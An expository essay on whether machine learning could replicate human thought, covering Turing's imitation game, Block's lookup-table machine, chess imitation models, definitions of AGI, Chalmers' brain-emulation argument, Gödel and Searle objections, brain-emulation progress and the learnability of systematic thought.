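# Whether Machine Learning Could Replicate Human Thought, and What That Would Mean for the Arrival of Superhuman AI

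## What it means to replicate human thought

In machine learning, engineers let a program adjust itself until its outputs fit a large set of examples or earn a high score, instead of writing out the rules of the task. Programs built this way can now converse, write software and prove theorems. Their success has made it more important to ask whether a machine could replicate human thought, an old question in the philosophy of mind. The answer matters to forecasters because many people who expect superhuman AI soon believe that a trained system can reproduce human thinking, and that such a system will surpass it before long.

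Much of that reasoning depends on the word "replicate", which has at least three senses. *Behavioural replication* means producing the outputs a person would produce, including the person's mistakes. *Matching competence* means succeeding at what people succeed at, whether or not the outputs look human. *Process replication* means reaching outputs by steps like those in a human mind or brain. Replicating one particular person is a narrower form of behavioural replication, in which the system must produce the outputs that person would give.

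The best-known test of machine thinking, from Turing's (1950) *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, is behavioural. Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The game tests whether a machine can pass for a person, which is very different from testing its ability. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for half a minute before giving an answer that is 100 too low. Turing explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away. He also conceded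 that a machine might think in a way very unlike a person and fail the game for that reason, so he treated success as sufficient to show thinking but not necessary.

### Four hard cases

Chess programs have outplayed every human since about 2005, but they play differently from humans. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measured how often programs chose the same move as the human player in online games, using roughly half a million positions at each of nine skill levels. Stockfish, a traditional engine that searches through possible continuations, matched the human move 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched it at most 46 per cent of the time.

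Weakening Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it could search did not make it play more like a human, so the engines' strength alone does not explain the difference between their play and people's. The strongest version was still the best predictor of players' moves at almost every level, including the weak ones. An engine can therefore match a beginner's strength without playing like a beginner.

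A chess player may choose a different move in the same position on another day, so no predictor can reach 100 per cent accuracy. For this reason, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) object in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* that move-by-move accuracy penalises natural human variation. A better definition of behavioural replication is that the system makes each move, or each blunder, about as often as the person would.

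In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could converse sensibly for an hour with almost no intelligence. Programmers would first record every conversation short enough to type in an hour in which one party's replies are sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it continues this way until the hour ends. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers would model them on a particular personality, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. The machine would chat as sensibly as she does, but Block judges that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark beforehand.

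The obvious objection is that Block's machine would be too large to build. He supposes 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences an hour, which makes 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that a merely conceivable counterexample can refute such a claim. This seems right, but behaviour could still be evidence of intelligence even if it does not define it. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the behavioural test on the ground that no memorising machine could pass it. If so, an hour of good conversation shows that a system works out its replies by some means far more compact than a list. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather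 than its inner workings. Whichever account of intelligence is right, the machine copies Aunt Bertha's behaviour without copying her process, because she does not search a tape for her replies.

Block also thinks a mind need not work like a human one. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for human journals and make films people enjoy, but whose psychology turns out to run on quite different principles. He writes that it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He objects to the table because its processing is too poor, and this objection doesn't rule out intelligence in something with rich processing of an unfamiliar kind.

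Suppose a program writes one woman's emails so well that her colleagues never notice. It replicates an individual through a single channel. To do this it must match more than her style, because its reply to a technical question has to contain what she knows and the mistakes she would make. Research on imitation has mostly measured style, which is easier to replicate. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) gave six language models samples of product reviews by 100 people and prompted them to write in the same style. Most did poorly by a measure that distinguishes human authors well. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, appeared to succeed because it reused sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than human authors repeat themselves, much like Block's table on a small scale. Email may be one of the easier channels, since *Catch Me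 If You Can?* (2025) found partial success with news and email and more trouble with blogs and forums. These experiments prompted models with a few writing samples and did not test a model trained at length on one person's correspondence.

Chess gives a cleaner measure of how much there is to learn about an individual. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) adapted a general predictor of human moves to particular players, using only 20 games from each where earlier work had needed 5,000. Accuracy rose from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent, so the model could already predict most of what it could about a player from people of similar strength.

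The last case is a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain, in which a computer stores the state of every neuron and uses a correct theory of neurons to calculate what each will do next. If the theory is good enough, the copy answers as the person would and has the same abilities. It also looks like process replication, though Block doubts this. He suggests that a machine calculating what your neurons would do while you philosophise is mimicking philosophy, not doing it, but he admits that he has only sketched the argument. In a footnote, he allows that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent and excludes others because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours. A workable reading of "steps like those in a human mind" is therefore states that cause one another in the same pattern as ours. This reading must also specify the level at which the patterns are compared,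 because two systems can share the broad stages of a piece of reasoning and have nothing in common at the level of cells.

Replicating the process of human thought is roughly the strongest sense, followed by replicating human behaviour and then human competence. A faithful copy of the process yields the behaviour, and a faithful copy of the behaviour yields the competence of the person copied, so copying a beginner at chess yields only a beginner's skill. The reverse inferences fail because a lookup table can reproduce the behaviour without the process, and a chess engine can match human competence without playing as a human does.

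### How a machine learns

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a chess model built to predict human moves, which has 79 million parameters, and lists GPT-3.5, an older language model from OpenAI, at 175 billion. The parameters start out more or less random, and so do the outputs. Training then repeats a cycle in which the model produces an output and a formula scores how bad it was. The training program works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have improved the score, and shifts it a little that way.

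The score is called the loss. For a model that predicts human moves, Tang and colleagues use a standard one, which in slightly simplified notation is

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(aₙ)

Here aₙ is the move the person made in position n, P(aₙ) is the probability the model had assigned to that move, and N is the number of positions. The loss measures how unlikely people's moves were, on average, according to the model. With logarithms to base 2, a move adds 0 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, 1 if the probability was 1/2, and 3 if it was 1/8.

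Language models learn by the same formula, called cross-entropy loss in this setting, with tokens (words or parts of words) in place of chess moves. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, lowers this loss over a huge collection of text. Engineers measure the size of pretraining in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Pretraining alone is an attempt at behavioural replication of everyone who wrote the text, rather than of any particular person.

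In reinforcement learning, the model has no example to copy. It makes attempts, a rule or another program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers have trained the same type of chess network both by reinforcement and by imitation. Leela improved by winning games against itself. For the first Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took Leela's design and trained it to predict the next move in human games, using 12 million games for each level of skill. That many games would have taken Leela from random play to superhuman strength, whereas Maia came to match human moves more than 52 per cent of the time. Leela needs to search ahead to play as well as it does, but searching ahead made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse. A single design from Monroe and colleagues has since raised human-move prediction to 57.1 per cent and, in Leela, added over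 100 points of playing strength on the Elo rating scale. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) presents a predictor that takes account of the players' clocks and is a further 1.34 percentage points more accurate. In chess at least, whether a network imitates people or beats them depends on what its trainers score.

Current language models go through both kinds of training. Many, which developers call reasoning models, also write out pages of intermediate steps before they answer, trying and comparing several approaches. These steps often read like a person thinking aloud, but a good answer does not show whether the process that produced it followed them.

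### AGI and the trouble with dates

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, one of the 2026 paper's co-authors, coined it independently in 2001. Superhuman AI, which many writers call superintelligence or ASI, clearly exceeds the best people across nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is the fast, self-reinforcing progress that would follow once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The singularity is the point at which such progress would become too fast for anyone to foresee what comes next. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, ideally with a probability for each year.

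Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "some stated level" should be. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at the level of a well-educated adult and tests ten groups of abilities taken from human intelligence testing, each worth ten points. GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

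Three people could accept every one of those scores and still give three different dates for AGI. The first means a system that can turn to open-ended tasks nobody trained it for. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes roughly this view, which puts the date some years in the past. The second requires all hundred points and is still waiting for AI systems to gain memory. The third requires the most demanding profile that Burnell and colleagues describe, the 99th percentile of a broad sample of adults on each of ten mental faculties, and expects to wait longer still. No experiment can decide between their dates, because they differ only in what they mean by AGI.

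People who use the same phrase may still mean different things by it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines the claim that AGI is already here because current systems outdo a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim can hold if the comparison is made task by task, but it fails if the comparison covers the adult's whole profile of abilities. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and denies that "human-level" has any fixed reference point, because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. This is a fair objection to the phrase on its own, but it has less force against Burnell and colleagues, who name their comparison group (adults with at least an upper secondary education) and report where in that group a system falls. Some critics would not be satisfied by any score. François Chollet, whose position *The Rise and Fall of G in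 AGI* (2026) sets beside its rivals, argues that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason.

### The argument in four steps

With the terms fixed, the case for expecting superhuman AI soon can take this form:

1. A computer could carry out human thought.
2. Training can find it with the data and computing available.
3. A system that has it would not stop at the human level.
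4. Such systems would speed up AI research enough to bring superhuman AI soon.

Step 1, as worded, concerns process replication, the claim that a computer could go through the steps of human thinking at some level of description. In step 2, "it" becomes ambiguous between that process and the ability to do what people can do. Pretraining pushes a model towards the behaviour of people who write, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards success. Both score the model's outputs, and neither score depends on whether the model produced them in a humanlike way. Step 2 therefore needs evidence about the inside of trained models if "it" still means the human process, but performance tests are enough if "it" means the ability.

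Step 3 requires only that a machine match human competence. Strict behavioural replication would even be a drawback, since a perfect copy of Turing's witness would keep giving the wrong sum, 105621. When the AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel tells Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", he is talking about ability. Chess engines, for example, went straight past that point. Step 4 also requires only matching competence, in the narrower field of AI research. A program that designed better training methods by reasoning no human could follow would serve as well as one that thought like an engineer.

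Someone who rejects step 1 because they believe human thinking is not computation would still have to show that no machine can match the *results* of human thinking by other means before rejecting steps 3 and 4. Accepting step 1 doesn't establish when superhuman AI will arrive either, because a brain copy that is possible in principle might need more computing power than anyone will own for centuries. The argument becomes consistent if "it" means competence in every step, but this makes step 2 harder to support. Human brains prove that at least one physical process produces human competence, which is the most natural support for step 1. They offer much less assurance that training will find a different process that does the same, so the evidence for step 2 has to come from the record of what trained systems can do.

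## Could a computer carry out human thought at all?

The usual case that it could starts from the brain. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets it out as an argument with three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI.

The philosopher David Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, as the parts of a heart do. He uses "emulating the brain" to mean simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how people behave. He counts any artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human as an AI, and by "before long" he means within centuries. He adds the condition that nothing, such as a disaster or a ban on the research, stops people from using the ability once they have it.

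The third premise is close to true by definition. Anyone who rejects the first has to hold that something nonphysical intervenes in the workings of neurons. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that anything nonphysical affects the brain in a way no machine could copy. He doesn't regard the matter as closed. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the brain can be emulated.

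In 1950, Turing supplied part of the support for the idea that a computer could carry out human thought. He considered machines that jump between a finite number of distinct states, such as a wheel that clicks through three positions. A table showing which state follows which, for each input, describes such a machine completely. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can work through any such table, so one computer can imitate every machine of this kind. The related Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, says that a computer can work out anything a person could work out by following fixed rules, given unlimited paper and time. The thesis doesn't establish that brains are computable, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. It covers only rule-following, and whether a brain follows rules is part of what is in dispute.

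Turing acknowledged that the nervous system does not jump between distinct states as a digital computer does. A small error in measuring the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the size of the next. He compared the nervous system with the differential analyser, an early calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for π, but it could answer 3.14 a little over half the time and nearby values otherwise, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart. The emulation argument therefore assumes that a computer can approximate the brain's physical processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, with a random element to stand in for chance events. Chalmers thinks it can. Nobody has found a brain process that a computer cannot approximate in this way, though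 the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that one exists.

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. Turing had already drawn this parallel when he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, with the experimenter's judgement taking the place of natural selection. He hoped the experimenter would be faster than evolution, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can choose a change that fixes it.

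Two problems weaken this inference from evolution. Any creature able to ask the question lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, no matter how many planets it failed on, so our existence doesn't show that success was likely. Chalmers himself lists extraordinary luck and an unrepeatable history among the ways to resist the argument. Evolution also produced intelligence in living cells, so applying the result to computers again requires the premise about simulation. The argument does give a reason to think that a search can find intelligence before anyone understands it, but this is more relevant to training than to computability.

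### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of inference. If such a system can handle basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas (in 1961) and Penrose (in 1994) each used the theorem to argue that human minds are not computers. In outline:

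1. Suppose a computer program captures everything a certain mathematician could ever prove. The program is then equivalent to a formal system, S.
2. Gödel's method produces a statement, G, which amounts to "S does not prove G". If S is consistent, S does not prove it.
3. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore establish something that S cannot, which contradicts the supposition. S could have been any program, so no program captures the mathematician.

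Critics dispute the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that conditional too. To establish G itself, the mathematician must know that S is consistent. But Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if S is the whole of the mathematician's reasoning, as the argument supposes, the mathematician cannot prove it either.

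Lucas and Penrose therefore need people to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and there is little reason to think they do. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, built his system on axioms in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902. A defender can answer that people correct such mistakes, so their settled reasoning is consistent. That may be true, but the argument requires someone to know that a particular program is consistent, and a program that captured all of a mathematician's reasoning would be far too long for anyone to tell by reading it.

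Turing answered an earlier version of the objection, which rested on his own result that every computer must answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or not at all. He said that nobody had proved people to be free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to take much satisfaction in a machine's. Another machine may also correctly answer a question that the first gets wrong, so one machine's failure doesn't show that people can outdo all machines. For forecasting, a simpler reply is that programs now prove hard theorems without settling their own Gödel statements, and nobody has shown that AI research requires settling them either.

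Penrose went on to propose that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial devices that exploit the same processes. Those devices could be artificially intelligent, but they would not be computers in the ordinary sense. If Penrose were right, no number of ordinary chips would reproduce the processes, though they might still match the results.

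### Skill, complexity and understanding

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI when its programs consisted largely of hand-written rules, argued that skilled people, such as experienced drivers, don't consult rules. They understand situations through habits and common sense that nobody could write out as a list of facts. Turing discussed a simpler version of this argument, using the example of a traffic light that shows red and green together. He agreed that no set of *rules of conduct*, precepts a person can consciously follow, covers every case. But it doesn't follow that there are no *laws of behaviour*, by which he meant laws of nature as they apply to a human body, and failing to discover such laws wouldn't show that they don't exist. Turing had written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from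 its earlier ones.

Chalmers points out that Dreyfus allowed that the brain could be a mechanism that works below the level of symbols, as a neural network does. Today's language models are neural networks, and so is Maia, the chess model that predicts human moves. Nobody gave Maia a rule for when a club player will overlook a threat. Dreyfus's objection counts against only one way of programming a computer, which is to write explicit rules for it to follow, and the objection has held up well against that method.

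Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the broader claim, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that artificial general intelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport (2023) reconstructs their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. But they argue that no mathematics can predict complex systems like the brain, and that turbulent flow is among the simplest of these. The behaviour of such a system depends on a long history and not just on its last few states, and averaging over time loses information that matters.

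William Rapaport, a computer scientist, replies that the book conflates the claim that no *known* method can model complex systems with the stronger claim that no method *could*. Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim but support only the weaker. As an example of mathematical impossibility, they cite the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt, but they give no comparable proof for their own claim. To rule out new mathematics, they appeal to the authority of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also denies that a perfect model is necessary, since people drive cars and hold conversations with a very incomplete grasp of the world, and a machine could do the same. Landgrebe and Smith demand emulation because they assume that a machine can match human competence only by replicating the human process. Rapaport rejects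 this demand because AI researchers mostly want a system that does what intelligent people do, by whatever means.

Landgrebe and Smith have a better point when they argue that even an approximate model will drift away from reality exponentially fast. This makes it very hard to predict what a particular woman will say next Thursday. But her own words would also change if she could relive the week after a slightly different breakfast. A weather simulation cannot predict the rainfall on a day three months away, yet it still produces realistic weather, much as Turing's imitation of the analyser gave the right sort of answers. Rapaport's reply leaves Landgrebe and Smith with the claim that replicating human thought is difficult, and they may be right about that. His reply shows that they haven't proved it impossible, but not that anyone can do it.

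John Searle's 1980 objection is different because it accepts that a machine could perform as well as a person. He imagined himself in a room, answering written questions in Chinese by following English instructions for matching one set of characters with another. His answers could pass for a native speaker's even though he understood no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer only follows such instructions, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Turing had answered a related demand from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who wanted a machine to write a sonnet out of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by that standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person.

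The reply to Searle is still disputed. Chalmers believes that a system that copied the brain's computational structure, and not only its outputs, would also understand. But he notes that measuring intelligence by behaviour alone avoids the question. Searle denies that a program could carry out "human thought" if that includes understanding what one is saying. He does not challenge the claim that a program could do the work of someone who thinks, which is all that steps 3 and 4 require.

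### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for replicating the brain's processes at some chosen level of biological detail. A language model trained on a person's diary would not qualify. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or find that there was none.

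Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of its neurons at work, and a model that fits both. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, describes the largest whole-brain map so far, which covers 166,700 fruit fly neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour even with AI tracing the cells. The largest comparable human sample is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who report that researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording lags behind mapping. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, cell by cell, and researchers have recorded only around half in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Researchers also don't know which biological details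 an emulation has to include.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced a fruit fly emulation in a simulated body, which showed the gap between a map of a brain and a working one. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons wired according to a real fly's map, but a handful of its output neurons only steer separate controllers that engineers had trained to imitate a fly's walk. The team chose by hand how strongly each output affects the body. Simulated vision has little influence on what the fly does, and learning is largely missing. The wiring accounts for some of the behaviour, since the same brain model had already reproduced feeding and grooming circuits without a body, but the walking is behavioural replication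 added to a partial copy of the process.

Soon after the male fly's wiring map came out, hobbyists had simulated fly brains playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly playing Beat Saber had overlearned a single music track and hardly used its eyes. Mineault explains that a wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength and delay or the cells' electrical properties. The simplest simulations give every neuron identical settings and scale all the connections by one number found through trial and error.

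Researchers in the field are optimistic nonetheless. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as inevitable and a few decades away. Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 survey, gives a similar estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, where he also describes a way to map a mouse's 70 million neurons in about five years for $100 million. That is under $1.50 a neuron, while recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 a neuron, so his plan depends on methods that nobody has yet used at that scale. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, but nothing the company has shown of the fly makes that date likely.

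### What this gives a forecaster

None of the objections shows that a machine could never do what human thinkers do, and a forecaster can be fairly confident that it is possible in principle. But this may change a forecast only slightly. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance that human-level AI is possible at all and, if it is, a 20 per cent chance that it arrives by 2035. The forecast for 2035 is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent, and certainty that human-level AI is possible would raise it to 20 per cent.

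Step 1 gives no cost or date, so the 20 per cent must have another basis. Step 1 also doesn't specify a method. Chalmers names brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes, and doubts only direct programming. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He was cautious because the history of AI suggested to him that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

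## Could human thought be learned from data?

If the main obstacle to human-level AI is finding the right algorithms, as Chalmers suspected in 2010, machine learning offers a way round it, because engineers can leave the search to a training program. Step 2 of the argument for superhuman AI assumes that this search can succeed. It runs together three claims:

1. Representation: some setting of a network's parameters would make it do what a human thinker does.
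2. Learnability: a training method, given examples, would find such a setting.
3. Feasibility: the method would find it with the data and computing that people have.

Mathematicians proved a version of the first claim in 1989. Their universal approximation theorem shows that, for any continuous function whose inputs stay within fixed limits, some network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate it as closely as desired. But the theorem sets no limit on how many units the network needs, and it gives no method for finding their settings.

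A network may be able to represent a rule exactly and still be very hard to train to learn it from examples. Suppose hidden wires connect some of a panel's 100 switches to a lamp, which lights whenever an odd number of the connected switches are up. A small network can represent this rule, but a training program has to work out which switches matter. The usual methods improve a guess in small steps, but here a guess that leaves out a single connected switch is right exactly half the time, no better than a random guess. Testing every combination of switches would take about 10^30 guesses, which is infeasible, whereas a ten-switch panel would need only 1,024.

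Someone who treats each example as an equation can solve the large panel with algebra, using little more than a hundred examples. This works because they assume a rule of this kind from the start. Researchers call such built-in assumptions a method's *inductive bias*, and much of the dispute over learning human thought from data is about which biases that would require.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke, and finds that a surprising number are about what models can learn from data. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of the world. A large enough network could contain such a model, so the dispute is over whether training on text would produce it. The phrase "stochastic parrots" instead suggests a limit on what language models can represent,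 because it likens them to older programs that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Those programs cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, no matter how much text they learn from. Neural networks can represent far more, so the comparison is a weak argument about what they could ever do.

### One method for many subjects

Turing estimated that writing a program by hand to play his imitation game would take about sixty people fifty years. To save time, he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program.

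Turing also pointed out that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment can learn no more information than the rewards and punishments carry. A child who had to discover a poem this way would be punished many times before finishing. Turing therefore wanted other ways to teach, including instructions in a symbolic language. Pretraining avoids the problem by supplying a correct answer for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may get one score for pages of work.

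In the 1980s, researchers including David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton revived the idea of learning in networks of simple, neuron-like units. This approach, *connectionism*, stores what a network learns in the strengths of the connections between units. Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into the past tense without giving it any rules, and for a time it made childlike errors such as "comed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that these errors came from a sudden change in the training verbs, and that the network gave bizarre answers for some unfamiliar verbs.

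Sceptics had some reason to think such networks would never get much further. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that connectionist successes were mostly in pattern recognition, and that there were "principled reasons" why such models could not explain structured thinking. Rothschild (2026), who quotes him in *The New Associationism*, considers that position no longer plausible now that networks write poetry and solve Olympiad mathematics.

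His own argument is about the method behind these successes. In *supervised learning*, the loss measures how far each guess is from a correct answer. This sounds too narrow to cover much, since few tasks come with an answer key. Rothschild shows how engineers constructed one for very different tasks:

- In text, the missing word is the answer.
- For image generation, engineers add random noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise. It can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears.
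- In chess, the result arrives only at the end of the game. The network therefore learns to predict how promising a position is, with its own estimates from later in the game serving as the answers.

In each case the training program makes many small corrections using the same rule. Rothschild thinks this supports a modest *associationism*, the old theory that minds learn by gradually adjusting associations in response to experience, as Pavlov's dog learned to associate the bell with food.

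In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed a similar idea, that all parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, perform the same basic operation on different inputs. Mriganka Sur's group later rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use them to see, though less sharply than normal. The experiment shows that the cortex is flexible, but it falls well short of showing that one algorithm accounts for all human learning.

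Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, denies that supervised learning happens in nature, since animals such as squirrels learn without schooling. Rothschild answers that a brain could supervise its own learning by predicting what it will sense next and then checking the prediction. He also points to dopamine signals in mammals, which track the difference between expected and actual reward much as some training methods do. These parallels are suggestive, and he makes his conclusion conditional on AI systems turning out to be good models of human learning.

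Rothschild also cautions that a single learning rule is compatible with a great deal of built-in structure. Networks that recognise images became practical only with a design that processes every small area of a picture in the same way. Developmental psychologists he cites hold that infants start with biases specific to number, space and the behaviour of other agents. But the rule's success in so many fields does remove one old argument for innate knowledge, which was that nobody could describe a learning process powerful enough to acquire such knowledge.

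### John loves Mary

Carruthers was drawing on a debate that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had begun in 1988. They pointed out that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They called this property *systematicity*. It follows if thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and the mind has rules for combining them. But a connectionist network could learn to handle one of these thoughts and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that if engineers prevented this by building combination rules into the network, the network would just be a new way of running a traditional symbolic program.

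The argument shows that a network is not *guaranteed* to be systematic, which leaves open whether training could make it so. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested this with an invented language whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. "Dax" means a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" means three of whatever comes before it, so "dax fep" means three red circles. "Kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, then red. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples without being told the rules, and then had to interpret ten new phrases.

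The network was a small transformer, the design behind current language models, with about 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small tasks without building in any rules for combining symbols. Each task had its own randomly generated rules, so the network had to work out new meanings from a few examples every time. They then froze its parameters and gave it the task that people had done, after keeping that task's rules out of the training.

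| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the rules exactly | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, for answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

These scores come from the most systematic of ten training runs, with answers sampled from the network's probabilities. The network made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer. Its humanlike errors are less impressive because Lake and Baroni had added these kinds of errors to the training answers at about the rate people make them.

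A second experiment shows more clearly how much the training mattered. In SCAN, a standard test, a network sees the command "jump" on its own and must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27 per cent of these wrong. With Lake and Baroni's kind of training, the error rate fell to 0.22 per cent. But the improved network still failed every time the correct sequence of actions was longer than any it had practised, and every time it met any of three new types of sentence structure in another test.

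This is a good answer to the claim that networks cannot be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right, though, that the design alone doesn't guarantee systematicity, as the 99.27 per cent figure shows. Lake and Baroni concede that no child practises on thousands of made-up grammars, and that their method works only when a new task resembles the practised ones. They add that children are not born able to combine ideas as adults do, and that people need years of schooling for mathematics and logic. A network can match human competence if some feasible course of training produces the skill.

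### The words a child hears

Noam Chomsky argued that children cannot learn grammar only from the sentences they hear, an objection known as the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. To turn "The man is happy" into "Is the man happy?", a child could move the first "is" to the front or move the "is" of the main clause. These rules give different results for "The man who is tall is happy", where the first produces the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?" Chomsky held that children reliably choose the second rule, even though they hear too few revealing examples to rule out the first. He concluded that they must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider.

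Large language models form such questions correctly without built-in grammatical rules, which shows that text contains enough evidence to learn syntax without them. But Chomsky's argument was about children, who get far less evidence. By a common estimate, a child acquires language from 100 million words or fewer. A model trained on 10 trillion words is exposed to at least 100,000 times as many.

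In the BabyLM contests, which began in 2023, researchers test what a model can learn from roughly the amount of language a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 100 million words for the main track and 10 million for a harder one. Most tests present pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the car are lost" and "The keys to the car is lost", and count how often the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first contest that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, but so far not by means that are plausible for a human mind.

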